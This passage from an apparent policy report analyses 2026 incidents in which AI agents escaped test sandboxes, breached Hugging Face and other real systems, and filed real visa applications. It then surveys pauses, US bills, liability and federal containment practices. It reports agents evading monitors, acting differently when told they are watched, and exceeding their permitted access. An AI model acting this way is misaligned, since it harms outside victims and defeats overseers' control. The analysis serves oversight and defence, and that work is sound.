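But in its reviews of past runs, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the breach, "using the hindsight of our investigation", and a monitor adjusted to an incident will tend to catch that incident. The claim also leaves out the rate of false alarms, which determines whether staff take alerts seriously. And an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed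 to act on several warning signs before the breach, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion.

OpenAI's supporters can reasonably reply to the point about hindsight that investigators always test a repair first on the failure that prompted it, and that a monitor would be worthless if it missed a known attack. The exercise also showed that the agents wrote down what they were doing, which nobody could have assumed. OpenAI found them highly explicit in their reasoning about deceiving the scoring software. None of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors read, and it saw little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers.

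Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that safety testers found Astra could tell it was in a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Future models may be less open about their reasoning. If they are, monitors that depend on written reasoning will become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's system partly allows for this by also examining the model's actions and internal activity.

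Better evidence comes from testing monitors on attacks their designers did not know in advance. In September OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape from the repaired environment. They broke out of sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them, according to OpenAI's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI patched what they found. It added that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, so a more difficult route may exist. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a way agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two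 organisations had not verified the fixes.

### Voluntary pauses

Developers sometimes need to stop work to make repairs, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did so without a legal order. On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability, although Astra had played no part in the July attack. The company had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for dangerous cyber ability in its own safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk before.

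On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller ones. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI described the cost as great without giving a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million by itself.

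A second halt followed in September. On 2 September, a week after OpenAI published its technical report, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI says it contained the lapse. It later halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October after barring internet access for frontier training. The halt must have begun around 20 September, more than two weeks after the lapse.

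Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that the length of a delay matters less than whether laboratories give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that the public has no assurance that they will. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but withdrew the promise in February 2026.

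On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, Mathur reports. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also notes this wait.

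Amodei calls a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities and got a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during this time, so most of the work that leads to more capable models does not wait for the training run.

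The 14-day wait delays progress more in the same model, because it applies again each time a stronger system could speed up research. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress the group expects, the median delay would be about two weeks for AI that fully automates AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. These medians come from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The group also has a stake in the argument, since it favours a much longer pause under an international agreement.

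The estimate of two to three days counts against the pause as a way to slow AI down, but it is less relevant to the pause as a time for repairs. Whatever happens to the wider forecast, Anthropic gets six extra weeks to secure its computers and improve its training methods before the next model exists. The pause's value for repairs depends on whether six weeks is enough, which only Anthropic's own managers can judge.

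Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a pause has happened either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had merely reached a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. *Same Song, New Ticker* finds firmer evidence in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, which disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the post accepts that Anthropic did move something.

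## The case for binding regulation

Supporters of binding law want developers to fix what breaks. They object mainly to leaving developers as the only judges of whether their repairs and pauses are enough, so they also want a public authority that can demand evidence, set deadlines and order a halt.

### Why supporters want compulsion

Much of the harm falls on outsiders who never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and none of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had agreed to take part in Anthropic's. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa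 applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent a breach with an expected cost of $2 million to the developer and $10 million to everyone else. Even a developer that isn't reckless won't buy the safeguard if it counts only its own losses, although the safeguard would prevent $12 million in total expected losses.

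News reports often describe the July breach as a case of agents "going rogue". Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that this phrase treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. OpenAI trained the agents to persist, gave them wide freedom in how they pursued the task, and decided to restart testing on 7 July. Singh compares that restart with the decisions that preceded the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of those decisions, each time managers judged a technical problem manageable, they took that judgment as a reason to accept the next problem. Singh wants a safety team with the authority to refuse a restart, and a written record of the reasons for every decision to continue. A company could adopt both measures voluntarily,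 but outsiders would then have no right to see the record.

Supporters of patching want developers to lead because developers hold the evidence, but supporters of regulation think the law should give others access to it for the same reason. Outsiders currently need a developer's invitation to investigate. Singh notes that METR stands by its conclusions about the July breach, but acknowledged that its judgments during drafting and redaction were influenced by concern about whether developers would invite future investigations. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

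Competition adds to the problem, because a firm that slows down to be careful may lose ground to one that doesn't. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that competition does not rule out caution, but a rule that applied to every developer would reduce the disadvantage of being careful.

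### Liability and safe harbours

One way to correct the arithmetic above is to make developers pay for the harm. Ordinary negligence law requires a victim to prove that the defendant was careless, while strict liability requires proof only that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer in the example would face the whole $12 million loss, so the $5 million safeguard would be worth buying.

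Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable makes this argument in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026). Montel would divide responsibility according to who controlled what. A business that gives its procurement agent unlimited power to make payments would be responsible for the losses. If the vendor had promised that the agent could not pay unapproved suppliers, and a defect in the model let it do so, the vendor would be responsible instead. This division would not have mattered in July, since OpenAI both built the models and ran the test. Montel also expects insurers to add pressure by refusing to cover companies whose agents lack fixed limits and monitoring.

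Liability leaves gaps that other measures must fill. A victim must know whom to sue, and at first Hugging Face did not. Damages also depend on provable loss. The agents opened five customer datasets and disrupted little, so a court might award far less than the danger warranted. But a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay, and a firm has no financial reason to insure against losses beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

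Some proposals would soften liability with a safe harbour, a legal defence for firms that meet a stated level of good practice. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business there can use the defence when victims sue if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A similar law for agents might protect a firm that limited its agents' credentials, restricted their internet access and monitored every run. Firms would have a clear target and a legal reason to follow voluntary standards, without a regulator having to enforce them. The danger is that firms would do only what the law lists. A legislature could reduce that danger by withholding the defence from a firm that carried on after a specific warning, as OpenAI did on 27 June.

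None of the three main bills in the US Congress would create such a scheme for developers. They rely on disclosure, inspection and emergency powers.

### The FRONTIER Act

The broadest of them is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a US House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous 36 months.

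| Tier | Size | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any firm that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; register with the government; report regularly on risks from internal use |
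| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation for continuing assessment |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own published framework. A firm that promised little could therefore pass, although a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. An independent verification organisation (IVO) judges whether the framework itself and the firm's conduct are good enough.

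The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any weaknesses, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but it could not halt a model itself.

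The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escape from the developer's control. IVOs would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves much to judgment, since a very profitable model could justify more danger than a less profitable one, and there is no agreed way to measure either benefits or risk.

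If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, the department could suspend a model's development, sale or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. Defying either order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. Breaches of the reporting and verification duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

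*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for an incident report require no harm. They are unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The government would therefore learn about many events but could issue emergency orders only for the most serious. The bill also never defines "loss of control", so a developer has some room to decide that it has nothing to report.

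Other critics want more protection for whistleblowers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives them no way to report violations. Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill has been in committee since May 2025.

The IVOs' own accountability is also weak. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, favours competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes" over fixed rules that technology would soon make obsolete. Under the bill, an IVO would lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended sufficient corrections. But victims could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.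 This protection may draw more firms into a new market but weaken their reason to be thorough.

### Two narrower bills

The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, deals with stopping a system already in use. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced the bill on 23 July, but the bill was not a response to it. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

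The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these operators to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users or shut the system down. Operators would report covered incidents within 15 days.

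Such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. If the department determined that one had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, from restricting some accounts to a complete shutdown. A firm could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force during the review. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million for violations of the emergency provisions.

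The FRONTIER Act would let the government act on an impending risk, while the Kill Switch Act would let it issue an order only after an incident. A shutdown switch also can't reach copies of a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the Kill Switch Act would cover an incident like the July breach, because the bill excludes anything that occurs in structured testing.

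Moran's other proposal, the House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, is the lightest of the three. The Commerce Department would decide which models pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and their developers would have seven days to report dangerous events. They would also have to report dangerous abilities, such as a model that could speed up attacks on critical infrastructure, and near misses in which luck or a third party, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented harm. Violations would cost up to $2 million a day. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted in Gladewater Mirror's *Legislation would create federal framework*, supports the bill because it would give the government a view of dangerous models "without dictating how companies innovate".

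To encourage candour, the bill would bar courts from using a report as evidence against the firm that filed it. Governments could not use the information to regulate the firm or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a risk to national security or public safety. Victims and prosecutors could still build a case from other evidence. This addresses the worry that admitting a failure invites lawsuits, but it makes regulators depend heavily on the exceptions. A regulator that learned of a pattern of careless testing from these reports would have to show a public safety risk before acting on it.

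### State laws and preemption

Three states have already acted while Congress considers these bills. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

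Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it is the only one of the three laws that requires outside audits. The law firm then expected the governor to sign it soon, and by July Trahan's office listed it among the state statutes. Virginia has only ordered a study of independent verification.

Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. A federal rule is a ceiling if it displaces all state law on a subject, and a floor if it displaces only weaker state law. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state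 floor with a federal ceiling".

The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower but has no expiry date. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws on consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, protect minors, and regulate businesses that use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

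Under the bill, state duties would lapse well before federal ones replaced them. The preemption clause has no delay, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. The duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the first suitable organisation received a licence. If the bill became law at the start of 2027 and officials used all the time allowed, that duty would begin in mid-2028 at the earliest. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements are ready.

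State attorneys general would keep a role even if federal rules set a ceiling on state regulation. Those who opted in would receive incident and assessment reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority. They could also still sue under general consumer protection law.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum, so stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan has not released the full text.

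### Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia have moved more slowly than the European Union. Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By mid-2025 ministers had postponed the bill.

Australia proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, then set them aside in a national plan of December 2025 that relied on existing laws. The breach of the Medicare portal has reopened the question of whether safeguards should be mandatory. In November, Information Age reported that the government was planning a crackdown.

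### Objections and replies

Industry groups argue that separate state laws would subject developers to incompatible rules. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. He estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

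The figure also covers state AI laws of every kind, while the dispute over the FRONTIER Act concerns a few laws for the largest developers. Those laws have much in common, and DLA Piper found that the June draft borrowed heavily from them. A developer that must file a report in New York within 72 hours can send the same report to California with little extra work. But fifty different audit regimes would be a real burden, and a federal floor would still allow them.

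A second worry is that regulation favours incumbents, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with tiered requirements. A start-up that has not trained a frontier model has no obligations under the Act, and no firm needs an audit until it has spent $1 billion on AI in three years. But the Under Secretary could raise these thresholds and not lower them, so a dangerous model might fall below them as training becomes more efficient.

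The supply of qualified auditors is a more serious difficulty. IVOs would need people who understand frontier models but are independent of the industry that employs most of them. The bill partly allows for this. The duty to hire an IVO would not begin until a licensed one had spare capacity, IVOs could subcontract specialist work, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the market's size and independence. Yet a single licensed IVO with room for one client would start the countdown to the deadline for every very large developer. If the market grew slowly, companies would compete for a few inexperienced IVOs, or Congress would have to extend the deadline.

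Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsors the bill, warned against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", in a statement quoted by FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Her warning supports a single national law as much as it opposes regulation. How much such a law would slow developers depends on which measures it includes. Publishing a framework and filing reports would take staff time but would not stop a training run, while an emergency order could. American law also can't bind Chinese developers, whose freely downloadable models anyone can run. This limits what Congress can achieve alone and is part of the reason the employees called for an international effort in their July statement.

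The White House has preferred voluntary commitments, most recently in an accord with developers in September. In March it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Executive action can be quicker than legislation. Hoefer reports that after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Within days it put an official in charge of designing the process, and a day later three agencies published the voluntary practices on control incidents.

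A statute, unlike a demand from officials, could for example define an incident, fix a penalty and grant a right of appeal. These provisions matter to developers as well as to the public. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls it a serious problem when the government restricts AI companies through powers that were never designed for AI systems and that give those companies no due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders.

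Some laboratories want parts of this regime. Singh reports that in September OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent verification, which would apply to OpenAI itself, and Amodei also favours mandatory testing. Their support fits the argument about competition, since a company that already pays for outside testing gains if its rivals must pay too. It does not imply support for strict liability, shutdown orders or stronger state laws. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, and that Congress could move quickly on them.

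### After the midterm elections

Congress had passed none of the three federal bills by the start of December. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, but by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and considering advancing it without him. The Kill Switch Act was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January, when all unfinished bills expire. Moran's reporting bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

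The next Congress will be friendlier to regulation. In November Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and House Democrats chose Lieu as their caucus chair. The public also favours action. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans.

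But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats will have neither without Republican support. The FRONTIER Act began as a compromise in which Republicans accepted federal oversight and Democrats accepted limits on state regulation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to preemption before persuading Trahan. Her revision keeps the oversight but gives up much of the preemption. Lieu has said he would reject a federal ceiling.

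Lau and colleagues expect that states may act faster than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Each new state law would make a single national rule more valuable to developers, but would also give Democrats more to lose by agreeing to one that overrides the states.

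## The case for shared standards and outside audits

Standards can be published without a Senate vote. Three US agencies published detailed practices for containing AI agents on 16 October 2026, three months after the July breach, while the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing. Supporters want standards to spread one company's lessons to the rest of the industry. Because the standards are voluntary, supporters expect customers, insurers and courts to press companies to follow them.

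### What a standard adds to a repair

In 2026 an OpenAI model, like the Claude models, reached the internet from a test environment that Irregular ran and attacked a real site whose name matched a fictional target. Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all came from the same fault in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Irregular repaired the fault. A standard could go further and require every firm that runs such tests to confirm that an "offline" environment is offline before a model starts work in it.

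The founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, argue in SC Media that a weakness one company finds in its agents probably exists elsewhere, because companies build agents on similar models and connect them to similar systems. Yet each company sees only its own failures. The founders want companies to keep exact records of what an agent read and did, including copies of outside web pages that might later change, and to describe failures in a common format. They cite as a precedent NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of incidents and near misses. AIUC would gain from this arrangement, since it sells certification against its own standard.

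Standards can also change faster than statutes. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, and the October federal practices appeared five months after NIST held a workshop on AI incidents. But these standards can change quickly partly because they lack legal force. The EU's delayed technical standards for high-risk AI carry legal weight, so everyone involved has more reason to argue over the wording.

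A standard also gives buyers a way to compare products. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that many sandboxes are so badly built that they are easy to escape, and that until recently customers had no precise way to tell good ones from bad ones. The article recommends a scoring scheme, published in March 2026 and still under review, that rates a sandbox on seven layers, such as its network boundary and its handling of credentials. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces the limit, 1 if the agent can ignore it, 2 if the agent cannot get around it but an operator could change it, and 3 if the core of the operating system enforces it irreversibly. Two vendors could both truthfully advertise "network restrictions" even if one uses a setting that the agent's programs can ignore and the other uses a barrier they cannot remove.

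### The October practices

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the federal document mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies adapted NIST's existing guide to computer security incidents and drew on their own experience of testing advanced models.

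The agencies' definition of a control incident extends to limits that an operator has left "implicit". This makes it easier to include Anthropic's cases, in which nobody had expressly told the models to leave real companies alone. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system and need not involve hacking. The agencies' other examples, listed by the National Law Review, include moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

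The ten practices follow the life of an incident.

**Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** Operators should give each agent only the access its task requires, and discard infrastructure after one use so that no agent can leave anything behind for the next. Network traffic should go only to approved destinations, through a gateway that the operator monitors. The agencies warn in particular about agents copying a model's weights or running a model where nobody is watching. They advise operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Under the second practice, organisations should score the severity of events, hold drills, give outsiders a way to report problems and bring in independent auditors. They should start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. One assessment may cover several runs, which saves work but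 could leave an old judgement in place after the agents have improved.

**Detect (practices 3 and 4).** Operators should define the boundary of each agent's task, then monitor the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. They should also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal an escaped agent when it touches them. Agents should have no access to the monitors or the logs. Operators should test their monitors by attacking them. They should also treat whatever an agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor, because many monitors are language models, and planted text can mislead them.

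**Respond (practices 5 and 6).** The agencies recommend keeping the model's weights, its test environment, and time-stamped logs that include the actions the system refused. People should verify the important facts, and investigators should cross-check them with models from a different family, which are less likely to share the faulty agent's blind spots. Software should stop the affected agents automatically while the operator pauses similar ones. The operator then cancels any credentials the agents reached, rebuilds the compromised systems, and removes backdoors and hidden communication channels. OpenAI lost evidence of this kind in July, when its rebuild of Artifactory erased the agents' message board. Saved prompts and outputs may also contain private information, a problem that participants in NIST's May workshop raised, according to MeriTalk.

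**Recover (practice 7).** Before restarting, the operator should check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work. One suggested test is to replay the incident and see whether the stronger controls would have caught it. Leaders should document why they are resuming and what risk they accept. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not reinforce the conduct that caused it or make later misconduct harder to detect. For example, a model penalised in training only when a monitor catches it might learn to avoid the monitor.

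Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if those systems were only a step towards another target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security teams. They should meet their legal reporting duties and also volunteer details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. The agencies want these reports to explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as list the systems it entered. They also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

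The practices carry no penalties, and much depends on how a developer applies them. A developer could be "satisfied with the risk" after a careful review or after a manager's hasty decision. Outsiders can still use the practices to replace a general complaint about carelessness with questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether the company replayed the incident before restarting.

The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar raises a different objection, counting roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions by agents from four laboratories between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of the victims the article names was training or testing an agent when it was hit. The practices also leave out the tokens and service accounts through which an agent acts inside another company's systems, the part victims can see best.

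Delay makes this worse because, according to the article, audit logs are typically kept for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach, which would have left six days to secure evidence. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, which would have left them no time. The executive wants potential victims to keep logs longer and arrange in advance for laboratories to contact them. Practice 8 supports the second request, but a company that has never dealt with a laboratory cannot know that it needs such an arrangement.

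### Advice for companies that use agents

In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies published guidance that covers both developers and firms that build agents into their own operations. It groups the dangers into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability, and illustrates several with invented cases. In one, a company's support agent checks an outside component's permissions only at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the old approval, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. In another, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, although the employee has no authority to order it.

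The agencies advise organisations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to ask first whether simplifying or dropping a repetitive process would be safer than automating it. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), they also advise giving each agent its own identity, having humans oversee irreversible actions, and extending an agent's autonomy only as the firm's controls mature. The agencies conclude that until standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

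Companies already use agents well beyond the low-risk tasks that the advice recommends. An adviser writing in Observer describes firms connecting agents to email, customer records and payment systems without agreeing on what proper oversight is or what counts as an incident. Guidance that most users already breach is a weak benchmark, because a court or insurer would struggle to call a near-universal practice unreasonable.

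To fill some of the gaps, NIST plans to revise its incident-response guide for AI, study how firms should log agents' actions, and form a community of organisations to exchange lessons, alongside its AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its road map sets no deadlines. The report on its May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, also identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' duties, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

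### The scientists' letter

Three days before the federal practices appeared, 463 scientists from 34 countries, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for stricter containment. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, they want organisations that develop, test or deploy AI models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strong containment immediately and, by default, to "air gap" the models, or cut them off from outside networks. They also want governments and experts to set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models internet access. Developers would report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make the failures public.

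The federal agencies, by contrast, accept a connection if it leads only to approved destinations through a monitored gateway. An air gap is easier to audit, since an inspector can check whether a connection exists without judging its filters. It also makes the developer's work harder. An agent that needs a software package must get it from a local copy, and nobody can test how an agent handles the live internet without connecting it. The signatories seem to accept these drawbacks, since they present the air gap as a starting point until better methods exist.

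Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The letter partly supports his view, describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the models are, but a containment standard makes sense on either view because it would catch careless engineering as well as a capable model.

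The international body is further off. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had discussed with other G7 governments a "technology stability board" to evaluate models. Even testing by an ally's government can depend on politics. The Trump administration blocked US laboratories from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models until 11 October.

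### The White House Accord

The US government's response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Each company agrees to four layers of oversight. Each will run internal controls on its models' abilities and alignment, including controls to ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

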